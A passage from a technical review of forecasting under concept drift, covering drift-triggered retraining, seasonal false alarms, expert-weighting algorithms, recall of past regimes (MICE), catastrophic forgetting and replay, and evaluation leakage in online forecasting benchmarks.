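| Spectral residual with neural network, servers | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

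The autoencoder, a neural network that flags readings it reconstructs poorly, did best with a sliding window. The spectral-residual method, which looks for unusual frequencies in a series, did best without refits. When its output was fed to a neural network, the best training data differed between the two datasets. The longest series covered only 61 days, so the comparison could not show how much discarding a yearly season would hurt performance.

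The autoencoder with a sliding window scored 0.41 on internet traffic when refitted only after an alarm, compared with 0.46 when refitted weekly. On server data, it scored 0.36 with alarm-only refits and 0.37 with daily refits.

In *Prepared for the Unknown* (October 2025), Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues reported a similar test at the bank ING, which forecasts the processor and memory use of its servers two weeks ahead. They used 16 series from eight machines, covering about nine months. Their detector compared statistical features of the latest two weeks, such as variance and autocorrelation, with those of an eight-week reference period. If it signalled a change during a week, they refitted the model at the end of that week.

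Refitting on an alarm needed 50% to 67% fewer refits than the monthly schedule. Accuracy improved on seven series, by up to 6.7%, stayed the same on one and worsened on eight. Most increases in error were below 4%, but on Machine 3 the error rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. The savings were measured over the roughly 29 weeks left after initial training, enough for only six or seven monthly refits per series.

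Machine 3 had short, sudden changes. The detector is inactive after each alarm while it collects a new reference period, which is probably why it missed a large change. The first refit also came too early to include much of the new pattern. Monthly refits did not depend on an alarm and handled these changes better. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest refitting on a schedule for such series and after alarms for the rest.

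Machine 3's processor use later returned to its earlier pattern, and even a model that was never refitted became accurate again. Every refit in this study used all available data, so an alarm changed only when the model was refitted. Discarding the data from before the first alarm would have removed the earlier record of the pattern that returned.

### When a season looks like a break

The same loss can happen every year at the shop whose demand peaks in July and is lowest in January. In mid-November, average demand over the last 30 days is about 10 units below that of the previous 30. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so most detectors would flag it as a change.

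If the shop then discards everything before mid-October, it loses its summer data. After an alarm in spring, it would lose its winter data too. The model would never be fitted on a full year, so it would treat each change of season as new. ADWIN's limit on false alarms does not prevent this, because it applies only while the mean is constant, and the shop's mean really has changed, even though the change is temporary.

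More data or a more sensitive detector makes such alarms more frequent. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes this problem in a record of about 70,000 observations, where even the nature of the forecasting model's errors kept changing. A more precise method would have found change points throughout the record, so the analysis ranked change points by size and kept only the ten largest.

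### Removing the season or monitoring errors

The shop can remove the seasonal pattern before looking for a change, such as by subtracting demand on the same date last year. This also subtracts that day's noise, which doubles the variance. Suppose demand permanently rises by 5 units, and the shop waits until the rise equals three standard errors before it reacts. This would take 36 days if the shop knew the seasonal pattern exactly, but takes 72 days if it subtracts last year's demand. Subtracting the average of three earlier years shortens the wait to 48 days, and subtracting a smooth curve fitted to those years would shorten it further. All these methods use data from earlier years, so the shop needs to keep its old records even if the model no longer trains on them.

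Subtracting demand a week earlier from each day's demand needs little history and also removes most of a yearly season, because the shop's seasonal level changes by at most 2.4 units a week. But a permanent rise shows up in the difference for only seven days, after which both figures include it. Over those seven days, a rise of 5 units is less than one standard error, so the shop would probably miss it.

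In *Real-time Drift Detection on Time-series Data*, Ramanan, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2021) fit a flexible model of calendar effects and monitor the residuals. Their only test uses three months of simulated data. They interpret scores of 0.53 and 0.65 standard deviations as drift but report no comparison with data that had not drifted, so the test does not show how many false alarms the method avoids.

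Monitoring forecast errors is another way to avoid seasonal alarms. If a model has trained on earlier winters and includes temperature or calendar inputs, its errors should change little when winter arrives. In *Switching Scheme*, Baier, Kellner and colleagues (2020) used both approaches on hourly demand for New York taxis. For detectors that monitor demand itself, they first removed daily and weekly patterns by subtracting earlier values. For ADWIN, they recorded only whether each forecast was within 10% of actual demand.

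Both approaches can delay a refit. One of the demand detectors needed a full week of data for each test, to avoid reacting to short-lived effects. Recording errors only as hits or misses discards their size, so an error of 50% counts the same as one of 11%. And a model that forecasts only four weeks ahead produces no errors to check until four weeks after a refit.

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) found that detectors that monitor errors can also raise false alarms when a change is spread over a long period, as seasonal changes are. Detectors that monitor the data itself handled slow changes better but performed worse overall, with many false alarms on datasets with categorical variables.

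A correct alarm can also lead to the wrong response. A detector would correctly signal a problem with the supplier's 90-day model in the first cold week, but retraining it only on the days since the alarm would leave it with even less data.

Baier and colleagues avoid this by using the latest two years of data, which include every season twice, when they retrain after an alarm. For example, an alarm on 10 July 2012 leads to retraining on data from 10 July 2010 onwards. Their most accurate strategy was to retrain fully only if the last full retraining was more than a year old, and otherwise to update the existing model.

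## Recalling a past regime compared with learning it again

Baier and colleagues' two-year window contains every season but would miss the café's last bridge closure, which was three years ago. The café could keep separate records or a separate model for each regime and bring the right one back when that regime returns. For classification, *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) proposes learning a "fingerprint" of each regime so that an algorithm can recognise it later and reuse its earlier classifier. Recall is worthwhile if the algorithm can quickly tell which regime has returned and if learning that regime again from new data would take longer.

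### Weighting stored models by their losses

The theory of choosing among stored models treats each one as an "expert", meaning any source of forecasts. At each step, an algorithm averages the experts' forecasts using weights that add up to one. When the outcome arrives, it calculates each expert's loss ℓ and multiplies that expert's weight by

*e*<sup>−ηℓ</sup>

It then rescales the weights so they add up to one again. The constant η controls how fast the weights react. With η = 1, an expert's weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the others' at each step where its loss is 1 lower than theirs.

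If one expert stays best for years, the other weights shrink almost to zero. An expert that becomes good again would then need about as many steps to recover as it had spent losing. Herbster and Warmuth's Fixed-Share algorithm (1998) prevents this by sharing a small fraction α of the total weight equally among all *n* experts at each step:

*w*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − α)*ŵ*<sub>t</sub> + α/*n*

Here *ŵ*<sub>t</sub> is an expert's weight after the loss update. No expert's weight can fall below α/*n*, but an expert that did well in an earlier regime ends up with no more weight than one that never did well.

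Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, changed how the algorithm distributes the shared weight. In the simplest version, each expert receives a share in proportion to its average weight in the past:

*w*<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − α)*ŵ*<sub>t</sub> + α × (average of *ŵ*<sub>0</sub>, …, *ŵ*<sub>t−1</sub>)

The average includes the equal starting weights *ŵ*<sub>0</sub>, so new experts still get some weight. An expert that held nearly all the weight for a tenth of the past now keeps a weight of about α/10, however many experts there are.

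Suppose an algorithm combines 1,000 models for the café, with α = 0.01 and η = 1, and the best model's loss is always 1 lower per day than any other's. An earlier bridge closure made up a tenth of the record. When the bridge closes again, the closure model outweighs the model for ordinary mornings after about 11 days under Fixed-Share, or about 7 days if the algorithm mixes in past weights. With 500,000 models, Fixed-Share would take about 18 days, while mixing in past weights would still take about 7.

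Bousquet and Warmuth simulated 20,000 experts over 1,400 steps. The best expert changed every 200 steps, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Mixing in past weights had a lower loss than Fixed-Share after each of the four returns to an earlier expert. In a longer simulation, ten experts took turns being the best, and the cycle ran three times. Fixed-Share had a slightly lower loss in the first cycle, when every expert was new, because mixing in past weights gives extra weight to experts that have already done well. In the second cycle, mixing in past weights was clearly better, even though each expert had last been the best 1,800 steps earlier.

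Another of their simulations resembles the café's short closures. Two experts alternated as the best predictor, one for 200 steps at a time and the other for 50. Under Fixed-Share, 50 steps were too few for the second expert to gain enough weight, so the algorithm never switched to it. With past weights, the second expert began each of its periods with slightly more weight than the one before. After five periods, it could gain enough weight for the algorithm to switch to it before the period ended.

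### How much memory can save

An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark chosen in hindsight. The benchmark here is the best sequence of experts that switches at most *k* times among at most *m* different experts. If *m* is much smaller than *k*, most switches return to an expert used earlier. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory*, point out that this case is natural for data with a periodic pattern.

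Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, compare upper limits on regret for 500,000 experts, 4,000 steps and 40 switches. The table breaks down the limits for three distinct experts and log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave the actual outcome. A forecast that gave the outcome a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

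| Part of the limit | Fixed-Share | Earlier efficient method with memory | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right experts | 538 | 39 | 39 |
| Locating the switches | 184 | 368 | 184 |
| Choosing among the three experts | – | 42 | 42 |
| Remaining terms | 40 | 82 | 43 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 762 | 532 | 308 |

Fixed-Share has to find the right expert among 500,000 in each of the 41 stretches between switches, which adds ln 500,000, or 13.1, to its loss each time. An algorithm with memory incurs this extra loss only three times.

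The earlier method, developed by Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, loses part of this saving because its limit counts the time of every switch twice. The method treats each expert as either awake or asleep, without coordinating them, so one expert falling asleep and the next waking up are two separate events to locate.

The ideal limit counts each switch once, but the known way to reach it requires running a separate algorithm for each of the roughly 20 quadrillion possible groups of three experts.

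Robinson and Herbster lowered the efficient limit to 505. A tighter calculation for the earlier method already gives 514, so the improvement is small in this example. One of their two algorithms is the earlier method in another form, and its better limit comes entirely from a new proof. This algorithm stores only two numbers per expert, the current weight and a running average of past weights.

Robinson and Herbster's analysis makes more difference when there are many regimes. With more than about 19 distinct experts in the 41 stretches, the earlier method's limit is worse than Fixed-Share's. Their limit is never worse than Fixed-Share's in this example, and the two are equal if every stretch needs a new expert.

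These figures are worst-case guarantees, and actual losses may be much lower or differ less between methods. The guarantees also depend on choosing α well, which requires knowing roughly how many switches there will be. The recommended settings can be poor in practice, as *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) found when combining 35 forecasts of hourly demand in Slovakia from 2005 to 2007.

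For the late-morning hour it examined, the best single expert had a root mean squared error of 30.4 MW, and the best fixed weighted average had 29.2 MW. The best sequence of experts with up to 50 switches had an error of 23.1 MW, but finding that sequence required knowing all the outcomes. Algorithms that updated the weights day by day, with their settings also chosen in hindsight, improved on the best fixed average by about 3%. Even so, two of the top three teams in a contest to forecast a city's electricity load during the COVID lockdown combined experts in this way, according to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021).

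### When there is no fixed list of experts

A finite list of experts suits a forecaster who has already fitted a model for each regime, but it is less suitable when the algorithm must learn the models' parameters. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) studied a learner that must find *d* continuous parameters for each regime.

Learning a regime's *d* parameters again after each of *k* switches gives regret of about *dk*. With memory of all *m* regimes and unlimited computing time, the regret could fall to about *md* + *k*. Assos and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can achieve this in general, and that the lower bound on regret for fast algorithms is close to *k*√*d*. Both results assume a conjecture about how hard it is to find hidden patterns in random networks. With 25 parameters, 100 switches and two regimes, the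 three expressions are 2,500, 150 and 500, leaving out constants and logarithms. The best known fast algorithms have regret of about *dk*, so it is not known whether memory can help them at all in the worst case.

The result applies to losses such as the squared error of a linear regression, where each observation gives information about only one combination of the parameters. If each observation gives information about every parameter (a "strongly convex" loss), learning again after a switch adds about the same extra loss however many parameters there are. In that case, fast algorithms already achieve the best possible dependence on the number of switches without any memory of past regimes.

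### The value of recalling a regime

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, give a formula for how much accuracy a stored regime adds. Suppose a regime returns for *J* batches of *B* observations each, and the correct answers for a batch arrive only after the algorithm has predicted it. Let *a*(*n*) be the accuracy of a model that has seen *n* observations from this regime, which is its learning curve. If the algorithm has *N* stored observations from earlier visits, its average gain over a learner that starts afresh is

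(1/*J*) × Σ max(0, *a*(*N*) − *a*(*jB*)) + first-batch term

The sum runs from *j* = 1 to *J* − 1. The first-batch term covers the batch that both methods must predict before they have any answers from the returned regime, and it lies between −1/*J* and 1/*J*. The rest of the gain is the average gap between the stored regime's accuracy and the learning curve.

The table shows two invented regimes that return for 1,000 observations in five batches of 200. The algorithm has stored 1,000 observations from each regime.

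| Observations from the regime | Slow-to-learn regime: accuracy | Gap | Quick-to-learn regime: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 new | 55% | 27 | 94% | 1 |
| 400 new | 68% | 14 | 95% | 0 |
| 600 new | 76% | 6 | 95% | 0 |
| 800 new | 80% | 2 | 95% | 0 |
| 1,000 stored | 82% | – | 95% | – |

For the slow regime, the gaps add up to 49 points, or an average gain of 9.8 points over five batches, apart from the first-batch term. For the quick regime, the average gain is only 0.2 points. The average gain shrinks when a regime lasts longer. If the slow regime returned for 4,000 observations and neither method could use more than 1,000 at a time, the same 49 points would be spread over 20 batches, for an average gain of about 2.5 points.

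The formula holds only if the stored data come entirely from the regime that has returned. The better predictor must also clearly outperform the other on each batch, so that the algorithm gives it nearly all the weight. The learner that starts afresh is given the exact time the regime began, which in practice it would have to detect.

The same reasoning applies to numerical forecasts, with squared error in place of accuracy. Suppose the office next to the kiosk closes for 30 days, and the kiosk has 60 days of sales from earlier closures, with the same mean and the usual noise variance of 100. After *j* days, the average of the new sales has an expected squared error of 100/*j*, compared with 1.7 for the average of the stored sales. Recall lowers the expected squared error by an average of about 12 per day from the second day to the last, with most of the reduction in the first week.

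Recall helps for a shorter time when the past regime does not return exactly. If mean sales during this closure are 4 sandwiches higher than before, the stored average is better only until the kiosk has six days of new sales.

### How MICE stores and recalls regimes

Wu and colleagues built a method called MICE, short for Mixture of In-Context Experts. It uses TabPFN, a pretrained model with fixed parameters that predicts categories from examples in its context. Storing a regime therefore means storing examples from it, with no separate model to train. MICE works as follows:

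1. Cut the stream into segments. MICE tracks the errors of a predictor that uses the latest 300 observations, and starts a new segment when the error rate rises by more than chance would explain. It also closes a segment that has gone on for 500 observations and a few more batches without a change.
2. Merge similar segments. For each stored set of examples, MICE measures how much worse TabPFN predicts the new segment from that set than from the segment's own data. It adds the segment to the set with the smallest difference if that difference is at most 2 percentage points. Otherwise, the segment becomes a new set. MICE keeps up to 12 sets, each with at most 1,000 examples.
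3. Weight the sets by their latest loss. The candidates are the stored sets and three sliding windows of 100, 300 and 1,000 observations. Each one's weight is proportional to *e*<sup>−10ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its average log loss on the latest batch with known answers.
4. Limit the harm from following memory. MICE mixes the result of step 3 with the prediction from the latest 1,000 observations, giving more weight to whichever has had the lower loss over roughly the last ten batches.

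Step 3 ignores all earlier losses because they mostly reflect the previous regime. A candidate that leads by 0.5 on the latest batch gets about 150 times as much weight as the next one, so a stored regime can get most of the weight one batch after it returns. But a single batch can also favor the wrong candidate, so MICE needs step 4.

For any data, step 4 guarantees that MICE's total excess loss over the 1,000-observation window is at most 1.39, with each batch counting 10% less than the one after it. Loss is measured by the half Brier score, a squared-error measure for predicted probabilities that runs from 0 to 1.

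This total covers about ten batches, so the guarantee allows an excess of 0.14 per batch, which is more than the window's average loss of 0.116 on the real streams in the tests. The safeguard did much better than the guarantee requires on 33 development streams, where the largest total was 0.15.

### Tests with known regimes

All tests of MICE used classification streams, so they do not measure its effect on numerical forecasts. Each batch had 100 observations, and the true labels arrived one batch late.

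The first test measured accuracy just after a past regime returned, using three kinds of simulated stream. In the first five batches after the return, a model trained on the latest 1,000 observations was 17% to 51% accurate, while one trained on past data from the right regime was at least 99% accurate. A method that detected the change and restarted from new data reached 81% to 88%, because these regimes take only about 200 observations to learn. Over whole streams from six simulators of this kind, restarting averaged 94.8% and MICE 95.0%, so using stored data was barely more accurate than restarting.

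Wu and colleagues then simulated regimes that differed in how hard they were to learn. Observations formed clusters, and each regime determined which category each cluster belonged to. Fifty observations were enough to learn a regime with 5 clusters, but a regime with 100 clusters took more than 1,000.

They measured learning curves in advance and used the formula to predict the gain over restarting for six combinations of regime difficulty and visit length. For the hardest regimes and shortest visits, the predicted gain was 10.4 points, and MICE without step 4 gained 8.6. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.94 for that version and 0.83 for the full method on new streams. The comparison covers only six combinations, but the formula did identify where recall would help most.

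### Why mixed data remove the gain

Stored data lose their value when one set contains two regimes. In eight of the simulated streams, Wu and colleagues cut the data every 500 observations, where the regimes changed, and stored sets beat restarting by 3.09 points. When they moved each change 200 observations into a segment, stored sets did 3.67 points worse than restarting. Moving the cuts to match the changes again brought the gain back to 3.01 points.

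A segment that crosses a change contains 200 observations from one regime and 300 from the next. In these tests the two regimes have the same inputs but often assign them to different categories, so the model is trained on conflicting examples with nothing to indicate which rule applies. With unlimited data, a model would in theory predict the more common category and match the majority regime perfectly. With only a few hundred examples, those from the minority regime can by chance outnumber the rest in parts of the data, which makes predictions unreliable.

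Numerical forecasts lack even that theoretical protection, because the forecast that minimises squared error is the mean. Suppose 60% of the days in the kiosk's stored set average 100 sandwiches and 40% average 140. The mean is 116, which is 16 too high for the first regime and 24 too low for the second.

The same problem affects models that keep learning as data arrive. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) gives the example of a series with a block of ones, a block of zeros and another block of ones. A model estimates the chance of a one from the share of ones it has seen. If each block has 100 values and the model learns from every block, it starts the third block with an estimate of 50%, and its total log loss in that block is about 53. If it learns only from the blocks of ones, it starts at 99% and its log loss is about 0.7.

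Koolen and van Erven also distinguish two ways of pausing a model while another regime is in force. A "frozen" model continues from where it stopped, while a "sleeping" model accounts for the time that has passed. If the café's trade has grown by 5% a year since the last closure, a frozen model would start from sales of three years ago, and a sleeping model with a growth term would start higher.

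MICE's change detection avoided most of the mixing in the simulated streams. On 72 new streams with changes at random points, it detected 570 of the 576 changes in the same batch or the next one. In 88% of the segments, at least 95% of the data came from a single regime. MICE beat restarting on 70 of the 72 streams, by 2.85 points on average. With visits of 500 observations, the gain was 5.17 points, compared with 0.66 for cuts at fixed intervals. However, every change in these streams was sudden, and a gradual change would have no clean point to cut.

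### Results on real streams

Wu and colleagues also tested MICE on 29 real streams, including data on electricity prices, insects, weather and flight delays. The true regimes in these streams are unknown. The table compares average accuracy on the real streams with that on the 24 simulated streams. The last column gives each method's worst result relative to the 1,000-observation window on any real stream.

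| Method | Simulated streams | Real streams | Worst difference from the window (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 observations | 61.9% | 83.3% | – |
| Restart after a detected change | 84.1% | 81.5% | −9.6 |
| Average of three sliding windows | 81.6% | 83.0% | −1.4 |
| MICE without step 4 | 86.8% | 83.3% | −2.3 |
| MICE | 86.4% | 83.8% | −0.2 |

Restarting did far better than the window on the simulated streams but averaged 1.8 points worse on the real ones. The real streams probably had fewer clean switches between regimes.

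MICE beat the window on 24 of the 29 real streams, but the average gain in accuracy was only 0.58 points. Without stored sets, average accuracy was 0.35 points lower, so part of the gain came from combining windows of different lengths. The best candidate typically led the next one by only about 0.01 in log loss, which gives it 10% more weight. Without step 4, MICE followed these small differences too closely and was no better than the window on average.

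The largest gain, 4.7 points, came on a stream with a daily cycle. On that stream, a 3,000-observation window did about two points worse than the 1,000-observation one, probably because it included more data from other parts of the cycle. The shop's forecasts also got worse when a longer window included data from the opposite season. Wu and colleagues do not report whether adding the time of day as an input would have produced the same gain more simply.

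A longer window of 3,000 observations beat MICE on 21 of the 29 streams and took 0.42 seconds per batch, compared with 1.07 for MICE. MICE was still ahead by 0.31 points on average across all 29 streams because it led by 3.3 to 6.9 points on five streams with sharp changes. On the remaining 24, the longer window led by roughly 0.6 points on average.

This comparison does not isolate the value of recall, because every predictor in MICE could use at most 1,000 observations at a time. A version with larger stored sets might have done better. But as tested, a longer window would usually have been more accurate than MICE and needed less computation, unless the data changed sharply.

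On nine further segments, from records of Bitcoin transactions and network intrusions, MICE and the 1,000-observation window performed almost equally, averaging 98.59% and 98.57%. Wu and colleagues had predicted before the test that MICE would be the most accurate of the methods using TabPFN on at least six of the nine, but it was the most accurate on four.

### Measuring a learning curve before storing regimes

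A forecaster can use existing records to estimate how much recall would help before building a system for it. The café could fit its model on the first 2, 5 and 10 mornings of the last bridge closure and test each version on the mornings that followed. If two mornings are enough to show that sales have doubled, stored data will help for only the first few days of the next closure.

The electricity supplier's model would probably learn more slowly. To estimate how heating affects demand, it needs data from cold days at several temperatures, which may take weeks to collect. Last winter's data would improve its forecasts throughout that time.

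## Updating a neural forecaster without erasing earlier patterns

If the supplier used a neural network and trained it further on new data alone, its forecasts could still reflect last winter because training would start from the existing parameter values. This may be the only option if privacy rules stop the supplier from keeping old customer records. But months of training on mild days can overwrite what the network learned about heating, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A forecaster with the old records and the resources to retrain on the full history can avoid this.

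### Why new data overwrite old patterns

Further training on mild days would leave *b*, the supplier's two-parameter model's estimate of how heating affects demand, at last winter's value. But in a neural network, most parameters affect forecasts for both mild and cold days, so adjusting them for one kind of day also changes forecasts for the other.

Du (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay*, gives a condition for when this does harm. The gradient *g*<sub>old</sub> lists how fast the error on the old regime rises as each parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a small distance in the direction −*d*, and the error on the old regime changes by about

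−η (*g*<sub>old</sub> · *d*)

Here η is the step size, and the dot product multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. In ordinary training, *d* is the gradient for the new data, *g*<sub>new</sub>. If the dot product is positive, the step lowers both errors. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and improving the forecasts for new data worsens those for the old regime.

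Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradient of its error is *g*<sub>old</sub> = (3, 1) on the old data and *g*<sub>new</sub> = (−2, 2) on the new data. The dot product of the two gradients is −4, so a gradient descent step on the new data with learning rate η = 0.01 lowers the new error by about 0.08 and raises the old error by about 0.04.

Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data. If old examples make up a fraction λ of each batch, the update direction becomes (1 − λ)*g*<sub>new</sub> + λ*g*<sub>old</sub>. In this example, the error on old data stops rising once λ reaches 2/7 (about 29%). With λ at one half, a step lowers the error on old data by 0.03 and the error on new data by 0.02, so the network learns the new data a quarter as fast as it would without replay.

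The calculation holds only for small steps. When the stored examples come from several regimes, Du's condition also requires that their average gradient not conflict with the gradient for the protected regime.

Replay also needs inputs that distinguish the regimes. Without them, the network learns an average that is wrong for each regime, as happened with the kiosk when its stored set mixed two regimes.

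### When replay makes a difference

Du tested replay by dividing several datasets into five phases and training a network on each phase in turn. The replay version stored about 1,000 past examples and drew about half of each batch from them. The table shows average forgetting across the phases, in percentage points. Forgetting is the network's accuracy on a phase just after training on it, minus its accuracy on that phase after the final phase of training.

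| Data and how Du divided them | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Images of digits, two digits per phase | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| Flight delays, by group of airlines | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Flight delays, by date | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Without replay, accuracy on the first pair of digits fell from 99.4% to 41.3%. With replay it fell only to 95.2%, but the network learned later pairs less well. Just after training on the fourth pair, its accuracy on that pair was 79.2%, compared with 85.4% without replay.

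When Du divided the flights by date, neither version forgot anything on average. The same was true of a network that forecast the electricity use of 370 customers one hour ahead, whether the phases were consecutive periods or different groups of customers. In many cases, later training lowered the error on earlier phases. Du attributes this to gradients from different periods mostly pointing in similar directions when drift is mild, but the paper reports no measurements of the gradients.

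The electricity result is weak evidence that a network retains winter patterns through a long mild spell. The data cover four years, so five equal periods would each last nearly ten months and include most of the seasons. The network also took the previous 96 hours as input, which a forecast one hour ahead can rely on heavily. A harder test would train the network on data from April to September and then use it to forecast a week in January.

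### Replay, penalties and separate networks

*Attention-based Experience Replay Framework for Continual Learning of Agnostic Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists several practical drawbacks of replay: it requires storage, computation to select examples, and constant access to past data, and the growing number of old examples may crowd out the new ones. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) describes "pseudo replay", which trains on approximations of the old data instead of stored records. The paper's replay set draws more examples from recent updates than from older ones. This is the wrong emphasis for a yearly season, because in October it would favour September over last January.

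A second approach stores no examples and instead penalises changes to important parameters. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives its training objective as

loss on new data + λ Σ *F*<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>\*)²

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is a parameter's current value, θ<sub>i</sub>\* is its value after the earlier training, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the parameter mattered for the old data.

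Suppose a parameter's best value on the old data is 10, while the loss on new data is θ², which is lowest at 0. With λ*F* = 1, training settles at 5, and with λ*F* = 9, at 9. When a parameter matters in both regimes, the penalty only sets a compromise between them. It works better when the network can fit the new data by changing parameters that had little effect on its forecasts in the old regime.

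Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead penalises the updated network when its forecasts on the new data differ from the previous network's. In summer, this would preserve the supplier's old forecasts for summer days, but the network would not train on any cold days. According to *Foundation vs. Specialized Models* (2025), earlier studies of time series found penalties such as EWC and LwF often insufficient and replay significantly more effective.

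A third approach gives each regime its own parameters. In *cPNN*, Giannini, Ziffer and Della Valle (2023) freeze the current network whenever the regime changes and add a new one that takes the frozen network's internal signals as extra inputs. Later training cannot overwrite a frozen network, and the new one can reuse what the old one learned. In one simulated stream, a regime change swapped the two categories the networks had to predict. Over the next 50 batches, this method was 96% accurate, compared with 90% for a separate network trained from scratch and 87% for one that simply kept training.

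These tests used artificial classification data, and the method must be given the time of each regime change. It also adds a network at every change, even when an earlier regime returns, so the café would get a new network for each bridge closure.

### FSNet and OneNet

*Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) introduced FSNet, one of two methods designed for forecasting that became standard baselines. FSNet combines a slowly changing main network with small adapters in each layer that react quickly to recent errors. It also stores earlier adjustments so it can reuse them when a similar pattern returns.

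*OneNet* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) combines two forecasting networks, one that models each series from its own past and one that also uses relationships between series. It updates a long-term weight for each network with the exponential rule used for combining experts. Because that rule can be slow to react, a small additional network corrects the weights using only the latest step. The weights determine how much each forecasting network contributes, but both networks keep training on new data and can still forget earlier patterns.

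Zhang and colleagues reported that OneNet's mean squared error was 53.1% lower on average than that of the best earlier methods. However, their test procedure gave the networks information that would not have been available in practice.

### Tests that revealed the answers early

If a network forecasts the next 48 hours at noon on Monday, the last actual value will not be known until noon on Wednesday. The old procedure immediately trained the network on all 48 actual values, then moved forward one hour and had it forecast 48 hours again, so the network had already trained on 47 of the 48 values it was supposed to predict. *Act Now* (2024) described this leak and warned that updating a model online may make its forecasts worse once the leak is removed.

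A fair test with delayed feedback lets a model train on a forecast's outcomes only after they have all occurred. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) compared this with a test that allows earlier training, using a simple method that corrects each forecast by a running average of past errors. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, the method's mean squared error was 83% higher in the fair test with one underlying model and 110% higher with another.

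They also tested four recently published methods that adapt a trained model's forecasts as new data arrive. On one of five datasets, all four methods had a lower average error than the unadapted model. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement was 0.5%, and at least one method per dataset was significantly worse than no adaptation. These methods mainly train small modules around a fixed network, so the results bear more on the value of rapid updates than on forgetting.

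FSNet and OneNet change the forecasting network itself. Fentazi and colleagues note that the appendix to the OneNet paper already showed methods failing badly when feedback was delayed. In *Continuous Evolution Pool*, Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared FSNet and OneNet with replay and with ordinary training on new data. Each forecast began where the previous one ended, so no actual values leaked. The table gives mean squared errors, averaged over forecasts of the next 30 and 60 steps. All the methods used a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which looks for patterns across nearby time steps.

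| Data | Ordinary updates | Replay | FSNet | OneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.344 | 0.624 | 0.843 | 0.425 |
| Transformer load, every 15 minutes | 0.981 | 1.382 | 1.562 | 1.093 |
| Exchange rates | 0.542 | 2.909 | 3.486 | 1.130 |
| Road traffic | 0.691 | 1.110 | 1.466 | 0.673 |
| Weather | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.743 | 0.414 |

Ordinary updates did better than FSNet on all eight datasets, better than replay on seven and better than OneNet on six. Zhan and colleagues attribute replay's poor results to its limited memory, in which newer examples displace those from earlier regimes.

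FSNet did much better in a later comparison. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also prevented leaks in *Unmix Drift*, but their networks forecast many related series at once and updated at every step. FSNet had a lower squared error than ordinary updates in 10 of 15 combinations of dataset and forecast horizon. OneNet, tested with three types of network, had a higher error than ordinary updates in 30 of 45 cases. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why FSNet did better in the second.

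In 42 of the 45 combinations, a network that received ordinary updates beat one that was never updated. This suggests that even with delayed feedback, the benefits of training on new data usually outweighed any forgetting it caused.

Li and colleagues also propose a method for adapting the network before the outcomes arrive. It compares the latest inputs with the most recent period whose outcomes are all known, then rescales some of the network's parameters for the current forecast only. The method had the lowest squared error in 36 of the 45 combinations. Its temporary changes don't overwrite anything, but the network also receives ordinary updates and can still forget earlier patterns.

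### The Continuous Evolution Pool

Zhan and colleagues designed their own method for regimes that return when the forecaster cannot keep the old data. The Continuous Evolution Pool (CEP) keeps several copies of a network, each meant for one regime. Each copy has an "address" consisting of two numbers, the mean and spread of the data it has handled. The pool works as follows:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the latest inputs.
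2. Find the copy whose address is closest to these two numbers.
3. If the latest mean is more than three standard deviations from that copy's mean, create a new copy. The new copy starts with the same parameters and takes the latest mean and standard deviation as its address. A copy must handle 15 forecasts before it can split in this way.
4. Forecast with the selected or new copy. When the outcomes arrive, train only that copy and update its address. Skip the training if the outcomes themselves differ enough to trigger a split, since they may belong to another regime.
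5. Delete any copy that has been idle for more than 1.5 times as many steps as the number of forecasts it has made.

The address used to pick a copy of the model combines a long-term average with a recent one that counts four times as much, so it can follow slow changes without the pool having to create new copies. Because the pool trains only one copy at a time, data from the current regime cannot overwrite what the other copies have learned. Zhan and colleagues derive a bound on the extra loss that grows only with the square root of time, but they assume the regimes' addresses are far enough apart to identify the right copy almost every time.

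They added the pool to seven types of network on eight datasets. It lowered the squared error in 47 of the 56 combinations. The average reduction across all 56 was 3.5%, and the largest was 24%, for exchange rates. The table shows the network that improved most with the pool and the one that improved least, SegRNN, which processes a series in segments.

| Data | TCN | TCN with CEP | SegRNN | SegRNN with CEP |
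|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.344 | 0.309 | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Transformer load, every 15 minutes | 0.981 | 0.801 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| Exchange rates | 0.542 | 0.412 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| Road traffic | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
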